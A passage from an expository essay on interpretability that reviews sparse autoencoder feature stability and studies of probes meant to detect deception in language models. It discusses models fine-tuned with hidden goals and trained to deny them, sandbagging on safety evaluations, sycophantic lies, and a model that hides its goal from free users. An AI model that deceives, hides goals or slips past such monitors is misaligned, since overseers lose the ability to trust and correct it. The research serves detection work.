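Although the unstable features changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same part of the activation space. The autoencoders may therefore have found the same region but represented it with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The other 80 matched almost perfectly across autoencoders trained from different starting points, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

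Some researchers have responded by making consistency a goal of training, for example by tying directions to real data points or learning features in a fixed order. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than the originals and reconstructed the activations almost as well.

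A method that always made the same mistake would be perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't prove correctness. But checking for consistency does catch one kind of failure that label scores can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet automatically written labels for the features could still score well.

### When there is only one answer

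Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two training runs on different amounts of data will end up with the same features if four conditions hold:

- Both runs have the same training objective.
- Both have enough data to represent the activations properly.
- Training gets close to the best possible solution.
- The best solution is unique, apart from the order of the features.

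The proof assumes the fourth condition, identifiability. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the conditions hold. On Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations only modestly worse than one trained on 500 million, but just 2 per cent of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

A tiny example from Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, shows how identifiability can fail. Suppose a layer is in state $u$ half the time and in state $v$ the other half. Perhaps two equally common concepts, $c$ and $d$, always produce $u$ and $v$ respectively. Or perhaps concept $a$ is present three-quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two-thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, while concept $b$ is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces $v$. The second explanation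 predicts the same frequencies as the first:

$$P(u) = \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(v) = \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No amount of data about the states can distinguish the two explanations, even though $v$ always indicates $d$ under the first and is equally likely to indicate $a$ or $b$ under the second. Squires and Ravikumar prove a general condition under which assumptions leave only one explanation. Roughly, any redefinition of the concepts that fits our assumptions about both the concepts and how they produce activations must only relabel them.

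Peng and colleagues derive uniqueness from sparsity and variety. Suppose some of the assistant's misleading replies are about heaters and others are about loans, and the strengths of these properties vary freely. The misleading replies about heaters then fill one plane, and those about loans fill another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction for *misleading*. Diagonal features no longer substitute well because each diagonal fits only one ratio of strengths, so a dictionary that used one direction per reply would need infinitely many.

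They prove that if the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true and every combination of $K$ features occurs in the inputs, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features for some inputs. But the second condition is a strong assumption about real text. If every misleading reply were about heaters, there would be no second plane, and we couldn't separate the two directions.

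The theorem also doesn't establish that the hypothesis is true, so Peng and colleagues derived predictions from it. One prediction is that a small dictionary should find the most common features and larger ones should keep them. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single point, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary.

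Another prediction is that a broad feature lost through splitting should come back in a large enough dictionary. The table gives the share of words on which the best feature for "starts with *a*" was active, sorted by the words' first two letters:

| Size of dictionary | *ah* | *ab* | *ap* | *as* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

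In the middle dictionary, most of those words activated separate features for *ab*, *ap* and *as* instead of the broad feature. A *deception* feature from such a dictionary could miss most lies about loans if a narrower feature responded to them. The largest dictionary had both the broad feature and the narrow ones.

The loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest ones. So the cause may be too strict a limit on how many features can be active at once, rather than the size of the dictionary. This could also explain the results on GPT-2, because Leask and colleagues' dictionaries used about 35 to 44 features at a time, whatever their size. We don't yet know whether the predictions hold for the internal layers of a chat model.

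### Matching features between models

Since cosines don't work between models, the simplest way to pair features is to give both models the same texts and match features that are active at the same times. Peng and colleagues did this for their two embedding models, whose spaces have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in each dictionary had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a feature in the other, and 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The shared features included ones for trade tariffs, comments in source code and species of milkvetch.

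Correlated activity is evidence that two features respond to the same texts in the test, so a feature for deception could be matched with one for enthusiasm if deception and enthusiasm usually appeared together in those texts.

Another method is to train one dictionary for both models. A crosscoder combines the two models' activations for the same input into a single list of feature activities, then rebuilds both models' activations from that list. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, but the crosscoder treats it as one feature by design.

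Researchers can also learn a translation map, which identifies the active features in one model's activation and uses them to rebuild the other model's activation. An unrestricted map could match almost anything, as the triviality theorem about intervention tests showed, but this one can use only a short list of features.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that these methods have different aims. Let $E_A$ be the function that turns model A's activation $x_A$ into a list of feature activities, and let $D_B$ be the one that turns such a list into an activation of model B. Two things we might want are

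$$\text{translation: } D_B(E_A(x_A)) \approx x_B \qquad\qquad \text{concept consistency: } E_A(x_A) \approx E_B(x_B)$$

Translation can succeed without consistency. If $E_A$ describes the misleading reply at (1, 1) with the two axes and $E_B$ describes it with the diagonal, then $D_B$ rebuilds the same point from either description. The translation is perfect even though the two descriptions share no active features.

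Dhimoila and colleagues trained dictionaries for pairs of vision models with different goals and scored the results on both properties, where higher is better:

| Training method | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| each model separately | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| for translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| for concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| for both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| for both, with 1 in 100 inputs paired | 0.73 | 0.80 |
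| crosscoder, using both models' activations | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| the same crosscoder, using one model at a time | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Training for one property did little to improve the other. The crosscoder's consistency disappeared when it used evidence from only one model at a time, so combining the evidence had hidden a disagreement between the models. The same problem could affect anyone who uses a crosscoder to compare a model before and after deceptive training.

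In the row with 1 in 100 inputs paired, the researchers specified which activations came from the same image for only those inputs. For the rest, they only encouraged the overall distributions to match. With no pairs at all, the scores fell to 0.14 and 0.00. This is the same problem as in the rectangle example, and a few labelled points are enough to solve it.

The team also checked the scores against human judgement. Participants saw the images that most activated a feature in one model and had to pick out the images for its counterpart in another. They did better when the two features had a high score. This supports the scores for image features, but people can't judge from a few examples whether two features for deception would respond the same way to an unusual kind of lie.

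### Whether a subspace holds the whole concept

If autoencoders can agree on a region while disagreeing about its axes, it may be better to compare subspaces, which are planes or their equivalents in higher dimensions. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures of whether a subspace holds all of a concept and nothing else:

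- Retention is how accurately a probe can read the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is how accurately a probe can read the concept outside it.
- Purity is how often a probe gets a different concept wrong inside the subspace.
- Interference is how often a probe gets that other concept wrong after researchers remove the subspace.

A good subspace for deception would have high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. Removing it would leave the assistant's information about heaters intact.

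Naowarat and colleagues tried the measures on BERT's representations of short biographies, labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They found one gender subspace with a logistic regression probe and another with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Each subspace contained as much information about gender as the whole space. But much of that information was also present outside the probe's subspace, while hardly any was present outside the LEACE subspace.

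So the model stored information about gender in more than one place, and finding a subspace with everything a probe needed didn't rule out others. If the assistant likewise stored information about its deception in two places, a team could find and remove one but leave the other intact. Results on familiar data can also mislead, because the erasure method guarantees no leakage on the data used to find the subspace, but it leaked information on new data in tests on the speech model HuBERT.

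### The last digit of a number

Numbers make a good test case for shared concepts, because nobody disputes which numbers end in 3. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first looked at how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999, searching for patterns that repeat at regular intervals as one counts upwards. Every model tested, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, had strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. So did older sets of word vectors, and even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

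A pattern that repeats every ten numbers looks like a representation of the last digit. To check, researchers trained several kinds of network on the same text and tried to read the last digit from each with a linear probe. The probe was right about 87 per cent of the time for a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older design, even though the LSTM's ten-number pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

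Fu and colleagues prove that the pattern is necessary for such a probe to succeed but not sufficient, using an example in which the numbers lie along a line. If $r$ is a number's last digit and $m$ is the number formed by the digits before it, its position is

$$e(n) = A r + B m$$

With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, all numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.1, and all numbers ending in 4 lie between 4 and 4.1, so a probe can easily separate them. With $B = 1$, the numbers 4, 13 and 22 all land on the same point. The strength of the ten-number pattern depends only on $A$, so it is the same in both cases.

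The team then altered the training text to find the source of the patterns. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the patterns remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between passages, so that numbers no longer appeared in their usual contexts, the probe did much worse than with the original text but still better than chance. The network's design also mattered, since the LSTM learned a readable last digit once the researchers added shortcut connections between its layers.

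Two models can therefore share a striking geometric pattern even when only one has the concept in a usable format. There is some evidence that the format matters. The transformer trained on the original text later learned to add long numbers markedly faster than the one trained on random numbers, though this doesn't test whether the model uses the last digit itself. Researchers could discover all this because they knew the right answer for each of the thousand numbers, and nobody has a comparable set of answers for deception.

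### Features as the model's real units

There is good evidence that models represent many properties as directions, which is a modest version of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong feature hypothesis makes the much larger claim that everything a model represents is a direction with a single meaning that people can understand. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and a safety team could check the catalogue for anything dangerous.

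The best argument for treating features as real units is that many of them recur across random initialisations, dictionary sizes and training texts, and to some extent across models. The features that recur also carry most of the information. Peng and colleagues compare this to human languages, nearly all of which have words for rivers, knees and the colour red. Perhaps any system that describes a varied world with a few terms at a time is pushed towards similar terms.

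However, a recurring direction may not have a simple meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps count of the repetitions, but the count doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output. If a model had a direction for such a count, someone who only read the texts on which it was active would struggle to name it. It also isn't obvious which meanings are simple. Even *dog* can be divided into breeds, and a large enough autoencoder could give every example its own feature.

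A model may also do things that it doesn't represent. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead can prefer one move to another without any internal state that stands for the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. The shop's assistant might mislead customers in a similar way, through a dozen or so habits such as praising the product and answering briefly when asked about faults. Even a perfect catalogue of its features might then contain none that stands for deception.

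## Testing the standards on deception detectors

When we train a detector on one kind of lie and use it to find another, we assume that the two kinds have something in common inside the model. Researchers have tested this assumption on many kinds of lie, with very mixed results. To interpret these results, we need to know which replies a detector ought to flag, and the usual definitions differ on this.

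### What the detector should find

The standard philosophical definition of deception covers only attempts that succeed, but people who build detectors care about failed ones too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave out intentions and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a lie as any statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. Such a statement counts as a lie even if the model is playing a character who would believe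 it.

| What the assistant does | Strategic deception | Knowing falsehood | Contradicts default belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| It truthfully mentions the factory tests so that the customer will think the heater sound | yes | no | no |
| It leaves the fault out of its description of the heater, for the same reason | yes | no | no |
| It has misread the memo, and says there is no fault | no | no | no |
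| A tester who knows about the fault tells it to deny the fault, and it does | no | yes | yes |
| It plays a flat-earther, and says that the earth is flat | unclear | unclear | yes |

The shop's customers would want a warning about the first two replies, but a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would flag neither. The tester's case matters because the easiest way to collect false statements for training is to ask a model for them, so many detectors are trained on replies that involve no strategic deception.

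Role-play is harder to classify. Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions in a story. It is also unclear whether the character's beliefs count as the model's. The stress-test team counts false claims made in role-play as lies because they can do the same harm whatever the model's reason for making them.

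An assistant could also mislead people out of habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One clue is whether it keeps whining when the owner clearly doubts it. In the shop, researchers could tell the assistant that the customer has already read the memo. If the assistant denied faults in order to mislead, it would have little reason to deny this one, but a trained habit might lead it to do so anyway. The habit and the strategy may have nothing in common inside the model, so detectors need testing on clearly strategic cases, and Smith and colleagues argue that we don't yet have enough of them.

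A prompt can also change what a model believes. If a tester writes that the firm has repaired all the heaters, the assistant may sincerely deny the fault. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly supports it, the model says it once they remove the incentive to say otherwise, or the model had to learn it to do well in training.

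Williams and colleagues consider avoiding these difficulties by defining deception as persistently misleading users, whatever happens inside the model. But anyone who reads activations to detect deception assumes that internal states help determine whether a model deceives. So researchers still need to find states that work like beliefs and intentions, and a state may be belief-like only to some degree. The paper cites experiments in which Marks and Tegmark pushed activations along a truth direction and made models treat false statements as true. Even a perfect detector would leave ethical questions open. Of the three concealing mechanisms the paper imagines, developers should remove the one that hides dangerous abilities but keep the one that protects home addresses and the one that sends people with chest pain to emergency care.

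### From two instructions to a probe

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed an influential deception probe in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build it:

1. Collect short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present each statement as the model's own reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
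3. Record the activations at one layer for every token except the last five. This way, the probe doesn't see how the statement ends, and can't learn to recognise false endings.
4. Fit a logistic regression that tells the two instructions apart.

Goldowsky-Dill's team tested the probe on much more realistic cases of deception, including a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them backwards scores 0. This probe scored above 0.96, though it also flagged some completely honest replies.

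The result is impressive because nobody lies in the training examples. The statement is the same under both instructions, so the probe can only learn what the instruction changes. That might be an intention to deceive, but it might also be the role of a deceptive person or the fact that the prompt mentions deception.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in scores, and the choice of facts for less than 3 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But the examples labelled honest and those labelled deceptive differ only in their instructions, so the wording would strongly affect the scores whatever the probes had learned.

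With the original instructions, the probe scored 0.98 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.52 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know, it scored 0.37. It also tended to flag fiction. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, and the probe flagged this as deceptive. The team suggests that the probe may have detected a departure from what a loyal spokesperson should say.

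### Deception as a topic and as an act

A model can represent deception because the text is about deception. An assistant explaining how to spot a dishonest salesman has to represent dishonesty, even though it is being honest. The same assistant could mislead a customer in a conversation that never mentions honesty. A state that represents the topic helps the model understand and write about deception, whereas a state involved in the act of deceiving helps it choose what to tell the customer. The two states could share a direction, but a probe that detects one won't necessarily detect the other.

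To separate them, researchers need honest and deceptive replies that say the same thing. Hollinsworth and colleagues got some from versions of a Qwen model whose additional training had given them different hidden goals and a habit of denying those goals. When two versions deny having the same goal, the denial can be true for one and false for the other. Their probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. They had trained it on about 163,000 conversations, most of them unrelated to hidden goals.

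The topic is the same in both versions, so it can't explain this result. But the versions differ in training as well as honesty, so the probe might be detecting the presence of the goal rather than the false denial of it. In a second test, the team questioned each of eight versions about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The honest and dishonest denials in this test came from the same network but differed in topic. The probes scored 0.90 or more on five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. Neither test is conclusive, but together they are good evidence that the probes detect more than a topic.

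One version had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, while treating users of the free service normally. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers, but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model takes on a persona that, in a sense, believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is right not to flag the persona as lying, but an inspector who saw only the free service would not find out that the model promotes Bird Labs to business customers.

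Across the eight versions, the probes did about as well as the much simpler method of asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying a lie. The median scores were 0.908 for the probes and 0.913 for the simpler method.

### Eight probes and a flat-earther

Von Klinski and colleagues stress-tested eight earlier probes, including some from Goldowsky-Dill's team. They gave three language models 15 characters to play, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. For each character, they wrote about 100 yes-or-no questions that the character would get wrong because of its beliefs. Each model answered every question twice, truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in character. After filtering, 8,916 replies remained.

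Most of the probes distinguished true replies from false ones fairly well. But only the false replies followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. The researchers then placed both replies after the same instruction, so that the flat-earther says the earth is flat in one example and round in the other.

They also built tests in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the rule, while a wrong answer follows it. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

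| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| scenes with a motive for honesty or deception | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| simple facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

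The probe in the first row, which was built from two instructions, scored 0.17, meaning it usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive, apparently because that answer disobeyed the instruction. The last row shows the researchers' own probe, whose training included false answers that obeyed instructions and true answers that broke them. It also passed two other tests, one where the false answer was more likely than the true one and one where the model's character privately held a false belief.

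These tests bear on the first standard, sameness of reference. The imaginary falsehood detector scored 98 per cent until customers' questions separated falsehood from deception, and most of these probes failed similarly when the tests separated truth from obedience. Passing such a test rules out only one wrong account of what a probe detects. On the newer model Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both replies followed the same instruction, so it must be responding to some other misleading cue.

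A probe that followed the flat-earther's beliefs would score low in the role-play test, but it might be detecting lies correctly by another definition. A low score in the brackets test can't be explained this way. All the replies were short answers to factual questions, so we don't know how the improved probe would score a reply that was true but misleading. The researchers also didn't intervene on the probe's direction to see whether the models use it.

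### Types of lie

Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains lies that models produced in their own words. It sorts them by the reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its test sets to find out how much the type of lie matters. They trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from another collection, which contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and applied them to two layers of a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The table shows the results for an ordinary linear probe:

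| What the model lies about | Earlier layer | Later layer | Probe trained on the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| itself, in a game where it must convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| the answer to a question about a dangerous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

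The last column shows that the activations contain usable information about these lies. Its probes aren't perfectly comparable to the others, because they read the model's state after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive, while the others read the original reply. A probe trained and tested on one set can also rely on cues that occur only in that set.

A score of 0.14 is more informative than 0.5 because it means the probe consistently rated the lies as more honest than the honest replies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A less dramatic explanation is that the probe had partly learned to detect rule-breaking. The liar in this test claims not to know how to do something dangerous, which sounds like an ordinary refusal, while the honest reply admits to the knowledge. Such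 a probe would get these backwards, as most probes did in the brackets test.

The team also trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Each did best on some test set or layer, while the probe trained on the full mixture never did. More flexible probes helped only occasionally, and on Gemma 2 27B, features from a sparse autoencoder did about as well as the raw activations. The experiment tests geometry within one network. It shows that a direction separating one kind of lie from honesty needn't separate another kind, but it can't show whether the model uses different mechanisms for them. The researchers did no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise.

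### A few directions that carry over

A probe can fail in a new setting even when part of what it learned is right. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) looks for the useful part of a probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B's replies in role-played scenes and tested in three other settings. Yoo and Skapars first found the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. They then added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score in the new setting. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play examples.

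| Setting | Ordinary probe | Probe on the chosen components | Probe trained in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

About 15 components were enough in each case. In the third setting, where the model answers a follow-up question about the insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.87. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred badly, so the probe seems to have relied mainly on features specific to the role-play.

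The search used labelled examples from the new setting, which people running a monitor wouldn't have for an unknown kind of lie. So the researchers asked a language model to describe each component and judge whether it would generalize. A probe on the 19 best-rated components scored 0.88 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging.

This is evidence that different kinds of deception share some geometry, but it doesn't show that they share a single subspace. The searches for the three settings returned lists of 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five components appeared in more than one list. That might mean each setting has its own version of the concept, or just that many different lists would have worked equally well. Yoo and Skapars didn't remove any of the components during a conversation to see whether the model's behaviour changed, and they studied only one model.

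### What an instruction to deceive changes

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge the same statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", under three instructions. One told the model to be honest, one told it to be dishonest, and one didn't mention honesty. Llama 3.1 8B judged 97 per cent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10 per cent under the dishonest one.

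Linear probes could predict the model's answer, "True" or "False", under all three instructions. The researchers infer that the model preserves its information about the facts and changes the answer only in its later layers, but this doesn't follow from the probes' success. A model that obeys the dishonest instruction answers "False" exactly when the statement is true, so a probe for the planned answer is a probe for the truth with the sign reversed. Because the researchers trained a separate probe for each instruction, we can't tell from their results whether the probes detected the planned answer or the truth.

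The team also averaged the activity of sparse autoencoder features under each instruction. The honest and neutral averages were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. The dishonest average diverged sharply from them between about layers 10 and 16 of Llama's 32 layers. Some features seemed to switch on or off depending on the instruction. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, and one at layer 32 almost only under the dishonest one.

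An intention to deceive might explain the shift, but so might the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the instruction. A useful control would be an instruction that contains both words and still asks for the truth, such as "You are a dishonest and deceptive assistant, but judge this statement correctly". If the same features switched, they would be tracking the topic or the role. Long and colleagues also didn't intervene on the features, so their results don't show whether the features affect the model's answers. An effect can't be assumed, because in the truth-probe ablation study most of the features a probe relied on made little difference to Gemma's answers.

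### A perfect score from a shared template

High scores need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), probes trained on lies about geography, science or history were tested on lies about the other two subjects. All six combinations scored 1.000, which looks like strong evidence for a general representation of deception.

But every lie came from a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A program that searched the prompt for the words "fiction game" would also have scored 1.000 on all six tests. Changing the subject therefore tests very little, because the prompt format still separated the lies from the honest answers. Nyoma points out this weakness. The probe's score of at least 0.965 at every layer is another warning sign, because the earliest layers might be expected to contain information about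 the wording before any plan to deceive.

Nyoma then tried a harder test, training on the fiction game and testing on a bluffing game with different wording, in a different model. Because the models' spaces have different dimensions, Nyoma represented each activation as a list of its similarities to 48 neutral prompts. The average score was 0.82. The original template therefore can't explain all of the transfer, but both games still include an instruction to say something false. When Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts to match the length of the others, transfer between two of the three models persisted, but transfer to and from the third collapsed.

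The direction also did badly in tests of whether it causes the model to lie. In one test, Nyoma added it while the model answered eight questions honestly. All eight answers became wrong by a loose count, but they were fragments of fantasy, such as "Harmony" for Mercury, and none was a plausible lie. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying never restored the true answer. A direction that transfers can therefore still fail a test of causal role.

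### One concept or several

Probes may transfer poorly because the model has no single concept of deception, only separate representations of the various things we call deception. Or the model may have a single concept that the probes miss because they learn cues specific to their training examples.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to decide between them using Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, facts about fiction, and ethical claims. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They did no better when the model had to play a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies. But a single probe trained on all these cases together did well on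 each. The researchers conclude that the model has a general truth direction alongside more specific ones, and that training on one kind of statement fails to find the general one.

A joint probe would succeed even if the model had no general concept. Suppose that fabrications differ from honest replies only along one direction, and sycophantic lies only along another, perpendicular to the first:

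| Reply | Position | Probe trained on fabrications | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| fabrication | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| sycophantic lie | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The first probe uses only the horizontal coordinate, so it can't distinguish a sycophantic lie from an honest reply. The joint probe adds the two coordinates and detects both kinds of lie perfectly. But the model in this example has two unrelated representations, and the "general" direction is just their sum.

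Ying's team also found that a special measure of similarity between two probes predicted almost exactly how well one would transfer to the other's examples. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations $x$, the measure is

$$\frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\ \sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}} = \mathrm{corr}(w_A \cdot x,\ w_B \cdot x)$$

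The right-hand side is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test examples. If the second probe classifies these examples almost perfectly, any probe whose readings agree with it will do well too. The measure is useful because it needs no labels, but it is evidence only that two probes agree on a set of examples, and probes for different properties can agree on the same examples.

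The three strands of evidence that could separate the explanations are still incomplete. The simplest is a test on a kind of lie that was absent from training. In the example above, the joint probe would miss a third kind of lie if it were represented along a third direction. If training on more kinds of lie steadily improved detection of new ones, and controls ruled out shared wording, that would favour a common representation. Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest to running this test. Their probes learned mostly from lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation, yet they detected false denials of hidden goals. They also detected false answers to politically sensitive questions from models made in China, scoring at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, true and false political answers may differ in tone, so the hidden goals are the better test.

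Interventions, such as swapping states between two kinds of lie, provide a second kind of evidence. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model along truth directions, most of the specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the output. But the test used factual questions, which suited most of the specific directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that what detects deception can differ from what controls it.

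There is some evidence that sycophancy and instructed lying rely on the same parts of a model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how much they contribute to each behavior. The two rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 in seven models. The overlap among the most important heads ranged from 25 of the top 34 in one model to 7 of the top 26 in another. The rankings also measure only how much a head contributes, so they can't show that it contributes the same thing in both cases.

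The remaining requirement is better labels. If some of the "lies" in a test are things the model believes, a perfect detector will appear to transfer badly. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to hold hidden beliefs couldn't be shown to hold them, so a detector's success or failure on those models is hard to interpret. They built 13 replacement models whose written reasoning confirms the hidden belief, and still concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

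The evidence so far has strengthened the second explanation for one kind of deception, in which the model states what it believes to be false. Removing a misleading cue from the training data fixed several failures at once, and probes trained on a wide range of lies now detect some quite unfamiliar ones. These results don't show that models have one concept for everything in the first table. A salesman who mentions only the factory tests deceives without asserting anything false, and the broadest and most successful of these probes weren't built to detect that.

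## What each standard supports when checking that a model is safe

Suppose the shop installs one of the better probes on its sales assistant. Its safety team would like to be able to say four things:

1. The detector will fire when the assistant deceives a customer.
2. Suppressing the state that the detector reads will reduce deception.
3. The detector will still work on the next version of the assistant.
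4. The detector hasn't fired, so the assistant isn't deceiving anyone.

All four are about deception and the same detector, but they need different things to be the same:

| Claim | What has to be the same | Evidence that would show it | Tempting but invalid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fires when the model deceives | Reference: high readings have to go with deception in new cases too | Few misses and few false alarms on new kinds of deception, including cases that separate it from falsehood, disobedience and tone | "It did well on our tests, so it detects deception" |
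| Suppressing the state reduces deception | Causal role: the state has to do in the shop what it did in the experiment | Less deception in realistic conversations after suppression, compared with suppressing something else | "We can read deception from this state, so the model uses it to deceive" |
| It works on the next version | Reference again, and the position of the activations relative to the detector's direction and threshold | Labelled deceptive and honest replies from the new version | "The two versions have nearly the same geometry" |
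| Silence means no deception | Reference and causal role, for every state that could support deception | Reliable detection of deception that somebody else has hidden, and failed searches for other routes | "The detector works, and it is silent" |

How a team gets its evidence also affects what it can claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Researchers who only observe a model can find that its activations predict whether it will refuse a request. If they change the activations and the model refuses more often, they know that the change affects refusals on the prompts they tried. They don't yet know whether refusal has other mechanisms, or whether the change would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round refusals). The top of the ladder concerns single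 cases, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it answered.

The team also checked the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". Some researchers use these verbs out of habit, without meaning anything causal, so the count doesn't show that half the findings were wrong.

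### Detecting deception and reducing it

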